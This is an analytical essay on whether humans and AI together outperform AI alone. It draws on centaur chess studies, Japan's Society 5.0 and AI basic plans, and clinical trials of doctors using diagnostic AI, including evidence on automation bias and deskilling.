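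A chess game is a series of decisions, and one bad move can be enough to lose. If a player had an independent 1% chance of spoiling each move, she would spoil at least one in a 40-move game about a third of the time.

The condition also suggests that a person can stay useful by reviewing only the doubtful cases, provided the machine can identify them. Suppose the 98% machine can pick out a small group of answers on which it is right only 60% of the time. The same reviewer would raise accuracy on that group to 77%, even though reviewing everything would make the results worse.

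### What a person still adds

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh and Loewenstein (2024) tested this with simulated teams that played against another engine. Each team paired Maia, a program trained on human games to play like a strong amateur, with Leela, an engine that had learned only by playing against itself. When the two recommended different moves, a third program, the manager, chose between them.

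With partners of nearly equal strength, Maia alone scored 0.40 (counting a draw as half a win) and Leela alone 0.35. A manager trained on which partner's moves led to better results raised the team's score to 0.54. Shoresh and Loewenstein also tried an approximately all-seeing manager, which could simulate how both partners and the opponent would continue. With it the team scored 0.80, so there was much to gain from choosing well.

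The researchers then paired Maia with stronger and stronger versions of Leela. With the realistic managers, teams still made some gains at the first step, but the two most unequal teams made none. With the all-seeing manager, even those two teams gained. Maia still had the better move occasionally, but the realistic managers could not pick out those moves. No real people took part, and the managers could only choose between two moves, while the centaurs of 2005 could query their engines at length. Still, the experiment gives a plausible account of how a person's contribution can become unusable before it disappears.

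Skill at chess helped a manager less than one might expect. As manager, an expert engine that would have scored 0.94 by itself got the evenly matched team only to about 0.50. It seems to have chosen moves that suited a player of its own strength but that its weaker partners could not follow up.

Researchers partly disagree about what this implies for people. Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026), in *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?*, draw on an earlier comparison of conventional, centaur and engine tournaments. Once strong engines were involved, ordinary chess ability predicted results less well, and skill at selecting, configuring and tuning the engines became more important. They conclude that the human contribution can move to another level instead of disappearing. At the level of single moves, they call the person an "asymmetric error channel", with ever fewer chances to improve the engine's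 choice and many chances to make it worse. Shoresh and Loewenstein doubt that chess knowledge becomes unnecessary, because their trained manager had learned some of it, such as which pieces were under attack. They suspect that a centaur player who knew no chess would fail.

Both may be right, since operating an engine well could require some chess knowledge but not a grandmaster's. Neither establishes that the new role will last. Selecting and configuring engines is also a task with measurable results, and a program can learn to do it.

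The evidence is thin even for chess. Ciancarini and Pareschi distinguish augmentation, where a person and machine together beat the person alone, from synergy, where they beat the better of the two alone. They mapped 84 groups of chess studies from 2023 to 2026 and found only seven that evaluated synergy directly. None of the studies of large language models did.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

Outside chess, the best-known evidence is a meta-analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour*, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The researchers registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to choose an analysis after seeing the results.

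On average, the combination of person and AI did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is usually considered a small difference. It still did better, on average, than people working alone. An employer who compares staff with and without AI could therefore see a real improvement and never learn that the AI would have done better by itself.

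The average includes both gains and losses. Combinations gained when people alone were better than the AI alone, and lost when the AI was better. This is roughly consistent with the condition above, since people have more to correct when the machine is weak. Combinations also showed gains in creating content, but did worse at making decisions. One likely reason is that a person making a decision has to accept or reject an answer, while a writer can keep the good parts of a draft and replace the rest.

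These results are now mainly of historical interest, because all the experiments predate July 2023 and AI has improved greatly since. Better AI should make it harder for a person to improve the accuracy of decisions, unless people have become much better at knowing when to step in. The gains in creating content are harder to project. Some may have come from people fixing weaknesses that newer models no longer have, while others may come from the person knowing what she wants to say, which a better model doesn't replace.

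*Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions (2026)* studied chess players who could receive only a little advice. It compared recommending the best move with recommending the move that had the best prospects given how the player was likely to continue. The second method worked better, both in simulation and with real players, especially at low and middle levels of skill. A sacrifice, for example, may be the best move but poor advice for a player who will not find the follow-up. The result shows how to augment a person's play, but the engine would still have won more games by choosing every move itself.

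### Why people still play

Despite this, human chess still attracts prize money and players. *Blend of generations*, an announcement by the international chess federation FIDE, gives a record minimum prize fund of €1,000,000 for the 2026 Candidates tournament, which decides who plays for the world title. ChessBase (2026) reported that organisers expected hundreds of players at the world rapid and blitz championships in Istanbul that December. Even correspondence chess attracts newcomers. Entries for the preliminary round of its world championship rose by almost 23% between 2025 and 2026, although Tani could not find the usual 17 qualified players willing to enter the 34th final.

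People also learn from engines. Kasparov observed that a child anywhere could now have a top-level opponent at home, and that countries with few coaches had begun to produce prodigies. Bobby Fischer's 1958 record as the youngest grandmaster, at fifteen, stood until 1991, and by 2010 players had broken it twenty times. Game databases also contributed. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe an experiment in which researchers extracted ideas from AlphaZero, a program that had taught itself chess, and selected those absent from human games. Four elite grandmasters studied examples and then did better on their own. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help? (2026)* cites a similar finding from Go, where professionals made better and more original decisions after superhuman programs appeared.

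Engelbart would have recognised this as augmentation, because it improves the person's own understanding. It also avoids the condition above, since the machine is absent when the person decides. But it is little use to someone who only wants the best move.

People still decide what chess is for and which rules make it worth playing, while engines only work out how to win under those rules. FIDE barred players in the 2026 Candidates from agreeing to a draw before Black's 40th move. Most tournaments ban engines during play, but the correspondence federation allows them. In November 2025, correspondence players began testing a scoring system for drawn games that gives three points to the side that finishes with more material and one to the other, in the hope of telling players apart again.

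This arrangement works because spectators want to watch people play. They don't mind that an engine would have found a better move, and many run one while they watch. Sport and some of the arts are probably similar. But a patient mostly wants the right diagnosis, so the reason for keeping people in chess doesn't apply in a hospital.

### Where chess is a poor guide

Chess has a fixed goal. A player may change her plan, but she is always trying to win. In the open-ended problems that interested Engelbart, people can discover partway through that they want something different, and a person can help to work out the goal even if the machine is better at every step. The record of centaur chess therefore bears on the second assumption but provides very little evidence about the first.

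Results in chess are also unusually easy to check. Anyone can play two engines against each other thousands of times, and rating lists show how far engines are ahead of people. Even so, experts disagreed for years about when centaurs had lost their advantage. An employer choosing staff or a ministry drafting a pension policy may wait years to learn whether a decision was right, and may never learn what the alternative would have done. Because they don't know *a*, *f* or *r*, they could keep a reviewer who makes the results worse, or remove one who was catching mistakes that nobody had counted.

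## Japan's Society 5.0: coexistence as national policy

Since 2016, Japan's government has tried to get the whole country to work with AI under a programme called Society 5.0. This means choosing goals for people who want different things, whereas the rules of chess set the goal and Licklider's scientist chose his own. The programme is therefore a good test of the assumption that people set the goals.

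### The plan and its loop

Japan's Cabinet introduced Society 5.0 in its fifth science and technology plan, approved on 22 January 2016. The number comes from a simplified history of civilisation on the Cabinet Office's web page *Society 5.0*, which lists four earlier stages: hunting, agricultural, industrial and information society. The fifth is to be a "human-centered society" that achieves economic growth while solving social problems, by closely linking the physical world to computers and networks. The government also called it a "super smart society". The science ministry (MEXT)'s *2016 White Paper on Science and Technology* (2017) states the ambition to build it before the rest of the world does.

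Germany already had a programme, Industrie 4.0, for connecting the machines in its factories. Japan's planners wanted to apply similar methods to transport, health care, farming and much else. Yuko Harayama, who sat on the government's science council, told Hitachi Hyoron, a magazine of the electronics company Hitachi, that they chose the word "society" because society is the foundation of human life.

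MEXT's *Society 5.0 Envisioned on the Frontispiece* (2023) describes how the system should work. Computers store data about the physical world from sensors and other sources. AI analyses the data, runs simulations, and makes "predictions and decisions" about parts of society. The results go back into the physical world, and the cycle begins again. The Cabinet Office wants to build a digital twin (a working computer model) of every element of society, so that planners can redesign the model before changing the real thing.

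Suppose a shrinking town applies this loop to its buses. Fare cards record who travels, a model forecasts demand, and the software merges two routes so that the town needs one fewer driver. The next month's fares show whether the buses are fuller. Residents take part by riding the buses and producing the data. But the loop can only move the service towards a target, such as a low cost per passenger or a bus stop within 300 metres of everyone over 75, and the fare data cannot settle which target is better. The data also no longer includes people who stopped travelling when their route disappeared.

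The Cabinet Office wants citizens to play a "central role in decision-making" and expects human-centred values to guide the process. It does not say at which step in the loop citizens would play this role.

### What the 2019 principles say about deciding

The government gave a fuller answer in March 2019, when it adopted the *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*, published by Japan's Cabinet Office. The document starts from dignity, diversity and sustainability, and derives seven principles on matters such as education, privacy and fair competition. It rejects a society in which people depend too much on AI or use it to control human behaviour for the sake of efficiency. It also warns against relying on only one or a few types of AI.

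The drafters go further than Licklider, who expected people to set the goals "at least in the early years". They write that people still need to set objectives even if machines can handle complex processes, and that people "must judge and decide for themselves how to use it". This makes setting goals a duty that people keep even as machines improve.

The duty covers deciding how to use AI, which is different from deciding the matter itself. A mayor who lets software allocate the town's nursery places has decided how to use AI, but the parents have had no say. The drafters partly address this by asking for explanations and, where needed, open dialogue about how AI is adopted and operated, so that people can judge what it proposes. They set no penalty for ignoring the principles, and ask developers to write and follow their own rules.

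The drafters also write that AI can expand human abilities both by assisting people as a tool and by replacing some human labour. A fully automated service could then count as human-centric if it left people freer to do other things. This is a defensible view of what is good for people, but it removes most of the difference between augmentation and automation.

### One person, ten bodies

The Japanese government's most literal attempt at augmentation is part of its Moonshot programme, which funds ambitious long-term research. In *Moonshot Goal 1*, the Cabinet Office aims to create a society free from the "limitations of body, brain, space, and time" by 2050. It plans to do this with cybernetic avatars, robots or on-screen figures that people operate remotely.

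| Target date | Operating avatars | Extending abilities |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | One person can operate more than 10 avatars on one task, as fast and accurately as a single avatar | Anyone who wishes can extend their physical, cognitive and perceptual abilities for specific tasks |
| 2050 | Several people can together run large numbers of robots and avatars on large, complex tasks | Anyone who wishes can raise these abilities to the top level |

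*Moonshot Goal 1*, a page by JST, the agency that manages the research, gives two reasons for the goal: Japan is short of workers, and avatars could let carers, parents, older people and people with disabilities do work they cannot easily reach. The projects include robots for customer service, avatars that people with disabilities could control through brain signals, and tiny devices that doctors would steer inside the body.

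The 2030 target for operating avatars requires them to work without their operator most of the time. If each avatar needs its operator for a share *p* of the time, one person can serve *n* avatars only if *np* is at most 1. Each of ten avatars must therefore work alone at least 90% of the time. In practice the share must be higher, because more than one avatar will sometimes need help at once. If each of the ten needed help 10% of the time, at random moments, two or more would need it at once about 26% of the time, and all but one would have to wait. At 5% each, this would still happen about 9% of the time.

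In its picture of 2050, JST's *Goal 1* calls the person who directs ten or more robots a "principal conductor". The term fits if the person chooses the task and the robots carry it out. But the operator could instead spend the day attending to whichever robot is stuck, which is close to the semi-automatic arrangement that Licklider rejected.

The two reasons for the goal, productivity and inclusion, can also conflict. A woman who cannot leave her bed and serves customers through one robot has gained a job. If she can run ten robots, her employer needs nine fewer operators. That helps an employer who cannot find staff, but not the nine other people who hoped to work from home in the same way. Having one person run ten robots is more productive, so somebody has to decide how much productivity to give up to include more people.

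### The new law and plans

In 2025 Japan's parliament passed an AI law that promotes the technology, provides for guidelines and studies of harm, and sets no fines. It also requires the government to write a national AI plan. The Cabinet approved the first plan, the Cabinet Office's *Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2025), that December. The government's main worry was that people used AI too little. Digital Watch's *Japan plans first national AI strategy* reported that around 20% of individuals and 50% of companies used it. The government set out to make Japan "the most AI-friendly country in the world", and promised to strengthen human capabilities such as critical thinking and to keep studying how to divide roles between people and AI.

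The Cabinet replaced this plan less than seven months later. The Cabinet Office describes AI in *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) as changing from a tool that supports work into something that can make decisions and carry them out for organisations and society. It wants every organisation to assume that AI will be involved in its decisions and to review how it makes them. About 180,000 government employees are already introducing AI into their work through a shared system, and the government is drawing up rules for AI agents in public administration.

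Under the policy, people keep responsibility for decisions, but the government has not settled what this requires. It lists three arrangements under discussion. With a "human in the loop", a person takes part directly in the task. In the bus town, a planner could approve each timetable. With a "human on the loop", people design and monitor the process while the AI does the work, so the planner could watch a dashboard. With a "human in the lead", people control AI as a tool and keep the initiative, so the planner could draw up the options and ask the software to test them. She would be responsible in all three cases, but she would know much less about the timetable in the second.

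The Cabinet Office centres its policy on human agency, which it defines as the capacity to answer for decisions. The ability to set goals appears in a footnote, along with judgement, critical thinking and a sense of self-worth. Emphasising accountability is risky, because an official can be accountable for a decision she had no time to examine. The Cabinet Office acknowledges that AI agents may blur responsibility, and plans to keep reviewing who should be responsible when they cause harm.

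The government also plans to re-examine the 2019 principles. In December it wanted people neither to depend on AI nor to let it substitute for them. In July it warned against depending on AI and entrusting thinking and judgement to it, but no longer mentioned substitution in that passage. This change may indicate the direction of the review, though the evidence is weak because both English texts are provisional translations. It does fit a plan in which agents run entire operations.

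The government's science policy has moved away from Society 5.0 as well. The Cabinet approved a seventh science plan on 27 March 2026. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Promote R&D for Dual-Use Goods Technology* (2026), it is the first to call for research on technology with both civilian and military uses, and it raises the target for public and private investment from 120 to 180 trillion yen. In the Cabinet Office's January draft, *Seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan (Draft)* (2026), the planners keep Society 5.0 "in mind" but give priority to a strong economy and national security. Individual well-being remains an aim. The name Society 5.0 does not appear in the Cabinet Office's summary of the final version, *Key Points of the Seventh Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan*.

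### China and the European Union

China's government also describes its aim as human-machine collaboration. In its 2017 plan for a new generation of AI, the State Council called for research into systems that combine human and machine intelligence. Its "AI Plus" programme of August 2025 added targets for the penetration rate of AI devices, agents and similar applications, which is to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. These targets measure how widely people use AI, and a country could meet them whether people directed the work closely or hardly at all. Japan's wish to be the most AI-friendly country is a weak measure of coexistence for the same reason.

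The European Commission's Industry 5.0, set out in 2021, is narrower than Society 5.0. The Commission wants industry to be sustainable, resilient and human-centric, where "human-centric" means that production should adapt to workers instead of making workers adapt to technology. The people affected are easier to identify in a factory than in a whole society, and a union or works council may represent them. But Industry 5.0 does not itself give workers a vote on which machines to buy, and the European Union's binding rules on human oversight are in a separate law, the AI Act.

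### Who wrote the goals

Critics of Society 5.0 object that ministries and companies chose its goals. The membership of the council that finalised the 2019 principles supports this objection. Eleven of its 25 members held posts at companies, including Toyota, Hitachi, NEC and a Sony laboratory. Ten worked at universities or public research institutes, and the other four came from a law firm, a medical association, an AI association and a study group on technology for older people. No member represented a trade union or a consumer organisation.

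Some council members also have roles in related programmes. Hiroaki Kitano, the vice-chair, ran the Sony laboratory and led a task force on AI principles at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation. He now advises the Moonshot avatar programme, and another council member, Ryota Kanai, manages one of its projects. Keidanren had its own programme for Society 5.0. Its *Revitalizing Japan by Realizing Society 5.0* proposed joint projects with the government and goals such as equal quality of life in cities and regions. Many citizens would probably support that goal, but we can't infer from Keidanren's support how they would rank it against lower taxes or more privacy.

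Defenders can reply that the process was fairly open. An earlier Cabinet Office board, chaired by Harayama, included philosophers, lawyers and social scientists. The government kept minutes of the eight sessions in 2018 that led to the principles, and these were detailed enough for Maruyama to analyse statistically in *Analyzing the Discussion Process Leading to the Decision*. The government also invited comments on the draft, and BSA (2019), a software industry lobby group, sent an eight-page reply. Anyone could comment, but such consultations favour organisations that can pay staff to write long replies.

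Another criticism is that officials seldom define "human-centred". The 2016 definition concerns the benefits of growth and solutions to social problems, and later versions add security and well-being. A government could meet this definition by using AI to keep everyone healthy and comfortable without asking them anything. The 2019 drafters reject using AI to control behaviour, which rules out the worst forms of this, but they leave open how much say a person should have. Elmqvist and colleagues found a similar gap in human-centred design.

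The third complaint, that citizens appear mainly as sources of data, has become stronger since 2019. The principles said individuals should be "substantially involved" in managing the privacy of their personal data. A 2026 amendment to the privacy law lets organisations pass personal data to third parties without consent if the recipients use it only for AI development and other work that counts as compiling statistics, with penalties for breaking the conditions. A model trained on millions of medical records may help the patients in them, and asking each patient for consent could make the project impossible. But when organisations don't have to ask, individuals lose one of the few decisions they had in the loop.

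The best argument for Society 5.0 is demographic. In a village where nobody is available to drive a bus, the realistic alternative to an automated bus is often no bus, so it matters less whether a person with a machine would do better than a machine alone. This justifies a good deal of automation in places that are losing population, but not letting the same software decide which villages keep a service.

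Supporters also describe a division of labour in which people debate, for example, what good traffic is, and AI then controls the signals to achieve it. That would satisfy the first assumption if the debate took place and had an effect. In the 2026 draft, the planners want two-way communication that helps society reach agreement. But they introduce it by saying that strong promotion of science policy requires the public's understanding and support, so they seem to involve the public after the direction is set.

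In its 2021 *Science, Technology and Innovation Basic Plan (Overview)*, the Government of Japan admitted that digitalisation had become an end in itself and had mostly made existing work more efficient. The 2026 draft reviews the five years since, mainly by looking at money, papers, researchers and start-ups. The government budgeted about 40.5 trillion yen for science against a target of 30 trillion, while university staff spent 32.2% of their time on research in 2022, down from 32.9% in 2017. These figures help judge research policy, but they don't measure whether citizens gained any influence over the systems around them.

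### Which people set the goals

For Licklider and Engelbart, one person could set the goal, work with the machine and live with the result. Society 5.0 divides these roles. The Cabinet chooses national priorities, a city or company chooses what its system should achieve, and residents receive the service. People still set the goals, but that would also be true if a few officials used AI to manage everyone else. For a whole society, the first assumption must also require that the people affected by a goal can find out what it is and get it changed.

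Japan meets part of this condition. Its Cabinet answers to voters and has promised to revise the AI plan every year in principle, after hearing from experts and other interested parties. But each vote covers hundreds of policies, and few people will base theirs on the target set for a bus scheduling system. Such targets matter more as AI agents take over entire operations, because a software supplier or a junior official may choose them without anyone treating the choice as political.

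The change from a human-centred society to a strong economy and national security was a political decision made mostly in committee. An expert panel discussed the January draft at its twelfth meeting. On the day the Cabinet approved the plan, the prime minister chaired a six-minute meeting of the Cabinet Office's science council with ministers, academics and company figures (*Summary of Proceedings of the 84th Council for Science, Technology and Innovation*, 2026). Formal meetings are often short because the work is already done, so citizens who want to influence the goals would need a place in the earlier discussions. The next such discussion will concern their own role, since the July AI plan asks the Cabinet Office and other ministries to work out which judgements people should remain responsible for.

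## Doctors working with diagnostic AI

In June 2018, delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of doctors in the United States, passed its first policy on AI, using the abbreviation to mean "augmented intelligence". Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy* quotes the reason from a report to the AMA's board: artificial intelligence means methods that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, whereas in health care the methods should enhance a clinician's own decisions.

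The AMA also expected better results from this arrangement. AMA board member Jesse Ehrenfeld said that AI combined with an "irreplaceable human clinician" could outperform either alone, according to Health Data Management's *AMA issues policy statement on use of ‘augmented intelligence’*. This is the second of the five assumptions, and there was little evidence on it in 2018. The AMA also has an interest in the answer, because it represents the doctors whose role is in question.

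Delegates of the American Medical Association (AMA) reaffirmed the doctor's role in June 2026, and the association now holds that AI should be an assistive tool, not an autonomous decision-maker. *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026) reports that the AMA will press for laws under which autonomous tools work "at the direction of the treating physician". The delegates also asked for a study of how states might license AI that performs clinical work, so they evidently expect some such AI to come into use.

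A doctor can be formally involved in a decision without exercising any judgment. The AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, a 2024 policy report, cites a finding by the news organisation ProPublica that the insurer Cigna used automated tools to deny 300,000 claims over two months, with an average of 1.2 seconds of review each. The AMA objects to this practice in insurance, and the same objection would apply to a doctor who approves an AI's diagnoses at that speed.

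In early 2026 most American doctors were not using AI for diagnosis. In the AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which surveyed 1,692 doctors, 72% of those who answered the question on use said they used AI in their practice for at least one task. The AMA's headline figure of 81% also counts doctors who were unsure what their practice offered. The most common use was summarising research and standards of care, at 39%, while 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis.

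### Doctors compared with AI

A Microsoft study published in *Science* on 22 October 2026 compared the company's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, with doctors. The system starts from a patient's first complaint, asks questions, orders tests and then names a diagnosis. On 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it was right 83.2% of the time, against 36.1% for generalist doctors who could consult reference materials, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing*. On 325 more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80.3% and doctors scored 46.8%.

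The test conditions affect the size of the gap between doctors and AI. Without reference materials, the doctors solved only 22% of the hard cases, according to KultureGeek's *MAI-DxO* (2026), so an earlier comparison, in 2025, in which doctors could look nothing up, made them seem worse than they would be at work. Hospitals would also normally refer such cases to specialists or a team, and UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation* points out that neither took part. The cases were written simulations, and if a doctor or the system ordered a test that was missing from the record, software could make up a plausible result. Clinicians who checked 71 of the emergency records corrected the listed diagnosis in 13, according to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis* (2026), so some correct answers may have been marked wrong.

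None of this is likely to fully explain a lead of 47 points on the hard cases and 34 on the others. But no doctor in the study worked with MAI-DxO, so the study cannot show whether a doctor would make the system more or less accurate. Microsoft's next study, with patients at a Boston hospital, will again compare the system with doctors working independently.

### Doctors with AI

Several other trials do test doctors and AI together. In 2024 Goh and colleagues gave written cases to 50 doctors, half of whom could use OpenAI's GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Raters scored the doctors' reasoning without knowing which of them had used AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the median scores as 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors may have prompted it badly or dismissed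 suggestions that contradicted their first impression, but the trial did not test these explanations.

Goh's group got a better result in a later trial on managing patients' care. GPT-4 raised the scores of 92 doctors by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*. But *AI Consilium* (2026) notes that doctors with GPT-4 did not reliably outperform GPT-4 alone.

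Everett and colleagues tested a closer collaboration in *From Tool to Teammate*, a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored higher with either version of this method than with the usual resources, but not higher than the AI alone.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology doctors from 21 countries each answered 16 questions alone. They then saw an answer from an AI system called CORA, with links to its sources, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The counts in the paper imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so doctors who had always copied it would have averaged 87.5%.

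| Trial | Doctors without AI | Doctors with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 (median reasoning score) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 82% or 85% | 90% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% (calculated) |
| Microsoft, hard cases | 36.1% | not tested | 83.2% |

In all three trials of doctors working with AI, the doctors with AI scored below the AI alone, although the gap in *From Tool to Teammate* could be due to chance. The dermatologists corrected 31 of CORA's 92 mistakes and changed 67 of its 644 right answers to wrong ones. By the condition worked out for chess, a reviewer with those rates stops adding accuracy once the machine is right about 76% of the time. CORA ran on Llama 4 Scout, which was an old model by 2026, and a newer one would probably have left the doctors fewer mistakes to correct.

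*Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* is an exception. Its 68 students got the top diagnosis right 77.5% of the time with ChatGPT-4o and 32.4% without it, and the students with the model also did better than the model alone. The trial used only three cases, so one case that the model got wrong could account for much of the students' advantage over the model alone.

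### Screening and primary care

The best results for augmentation come from breast screening. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, as is usual in Europe. In the other group, an AI system first scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read most of them, and two read those with the highest scores. The radiologists could also see suspicious areas the AI had marked.

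Hernström and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025 that screening with AI detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, against 5.0 in the control group, with 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not always a benefit, since some would never have caused harm. A better test is how many cancers appear between one screening and the next. Gommers and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2026 that this rate was 1.55 per 1,000 with AI and 1.76 without. This shows that screening with AI was no worse on this measure, but not that it was better.

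MASAI is strong evidence that radiologists with AI can outperform radiologists without it. It had no group in which AI read alone, so it does not settle the AMA's larger claim. It also mixed augmentation with automation, because for most women the software replaced the second radiologist.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a less encouraging result from a 2025 trial in Kenya with 9,691 real patients and 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the country's primary care. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had AI assistance and 2.0% of the others. After adjustment the estimate favoured AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. Treatment failed so rarely in both groups that there was little room for AI to help. A better diagnosis also may not change the patient's outcome if the treatment would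 have been the same or the illness would have passed anyway.

### When the advice is wrong

To catch an AI's errors, doctors have to keep to a correct diagnosis when the AI suggests a wrong one. Jabbour and colleagues tested this in a 2023 trial with 457 American hospital clinicians, who assessed patients with acute respiratory failure. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. Advice from a deliberately biased AI lowered it by about 11 percentage points, and showing clinicians which parts of the X-ray had influenced the AI did not significantly reduce the drop.

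In the same year, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from AI. When the suggestions were correct, the least and most experienced groups were both right about 80% of the time. When the suggestions were wrong, the least experienced were right about 20% of the time and the most experienced about 46%. Experience helped a good deal, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong, though they normally got similar cases right.

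Other experiments find a weaker effect. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports an experiment in which pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample, then saw an AI's estimate. The AI led them from a correct judgement to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, and from a wrong judgement to a correct one in 29. Time pressure did not make switches to a wrong judgement more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The 7% understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 assessments include those in which the advice was right.

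Sources can make wrong advice more convincing. When CORA was wrong and the dermatologist had started with the right answer, she kept it in 23 of 25 cases if she thought none of the citations supported CORA, but in only 8 of 23 if she thought at least one did. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the wrong answers that seemed better supported may have been harder to reject anyway. The finding still raises doubts about the AMA's position that AI tools should show their evidence so that doctors can judge them.

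The dermatologists made more errors by rejecting CORA's correct advice than through automation bias. They kept a wrong answer in 61 of the 171 cases where CORA had the right one, and abandoned a right answer in 17 of the 48 cases where only CORA was wrong. Making doctors more sceptical of AI might therefore have lowered their accuracy. The dermatologists lacked a way to tell good advice from bad, which is harder to teach than trust or suspicion.

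### Bainbridge's argument

In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge, a British psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. Designers see the operator as unreliable, so they automate whatever they can. The operator is left with the tasks they don't know how to automate, and also has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

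Bainbridge thought people were badly suited to monitoring. Experiments on attention had shown that even a motivated person cannot closely watch a display where almost nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Designers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. The problem is deeper if the machine makes the decision because it can weigh more information than a person, and faster. The operator then cannot check in time that the decision is right, and can only notice when the result looks unacceptable.

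The operator needs skill to take over, but she loses it while the automation runs the plant. Physical skills fade without use. Operators learn how the plant behaves by acting on it and seeing the results, and they recall this knowledge quickly only if they use it often. Yet she takes over when something unusual has gone wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant by hand. The first operators of an automated plant can rely on what they learned before automation, which their successors never learned. Bainbridge concluded that the most reliable systems, which need a person least often, may need the largest investment in training.

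The argument shows that a designer cannot count on the operator as a safeguard while taking away what made the operator effective in that role. It does not show that automation makes a plant less safe overall, since an operator who handles emergencies badly may still have fewer accidents if the machine causes few emergencies.

Bainbridge's argument starts from the expectation that machines will do the routine work and people will get the hard cases. Diagnostic AI challenges this, because MAI-DxO had its largest lead over generalist doctors on the hard cases. If that holds in hospitals, doctors will not be needed for rare diseases the way operators were needed for rare faults, and much of their remaining diagnostic work could be monitoring, the task Bainbridge thought people were least suited to.

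### The colonoscopy study

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, 2025) is the best-known test of whether doctors lose skill after working with AI. Four Polish centres introduced AI that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

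A fall of six points is large, and it is what we would expect from Bainbridge's argument. But the study was observational, so the researchers did not randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI. They adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but other things also changed between the two periods. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, including those with AI, against 795 in the first, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. With AI, they found adenomas in about 25% of patients, which was also below the earlier rate. Something may have lowered detection in all the examinations, with AI offsetting only part of the loss.

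Three months is also a short time in which to lose a skill built up over thousands of procedures. The doctors may have kept the skill but looked less carefully after getting used to AI pointing out possible adenomas. Careful attention is probably easier to restore than lost knowledge. The study measured adenoma detection, not later cancers, and did not follow the doctors to see whether their detection rates recovered.

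Colonoscopy tests only part of Bainbridge's argument. The doctor still steers the instrument and examines every patient, so AI has not left her with only the rare cases. A stronger test would follow doctors who train with AI from the start. The rheumatology students more than doubled their score with ChatGPT-4o, but their trial does not show what they could do later without it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research on office work in which people with fluent AI help learned the least, though they felt they understood a great deal.

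Doctors worry more about trainees losing skills than about losing their own. In the AMA survey, 70% were very or somewhat concerned that students and residents would lose skills through AI, but only 28% were concerned about themselves. Among doctors with less than ten years in practice, the second figure was 35%. The gap could mean that people underestimate their own risk, or that senior doctors are right to think their skills are already secure. Bainbridge would have accepted the second explanation and worried about the next generation of doctors.

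### Do the remedies work?

One common reply is to train doctors to use AI. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Half received advice from a language model with errors planted in three of six cases. These doctors scored about 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors. Training did not make the doctors immune to the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether training helped. Few doctors have had that much training. In the AMA survey, only 11% of American doctors with any training in AI said they had received a lot.

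Another safeguard is a second reading. If two radiologists each miss one cancer in five, and their misses are independent, together they miss only one in 25. Sharing an AI can weaken that independence, because both readers may feel reassured when it leaves a tumour unmarked, and the second will then catch fewer of the first one's mistakes. MASAI used second readings only for the mammograms with the highest risk scores, and its results suggest that this was at least as safe as reading every mammogram twice. This is a good way to use scarce radiologists, provided the scores are reliable, since only one person looks at a mammogram that the AI wrongly rates as low risk.

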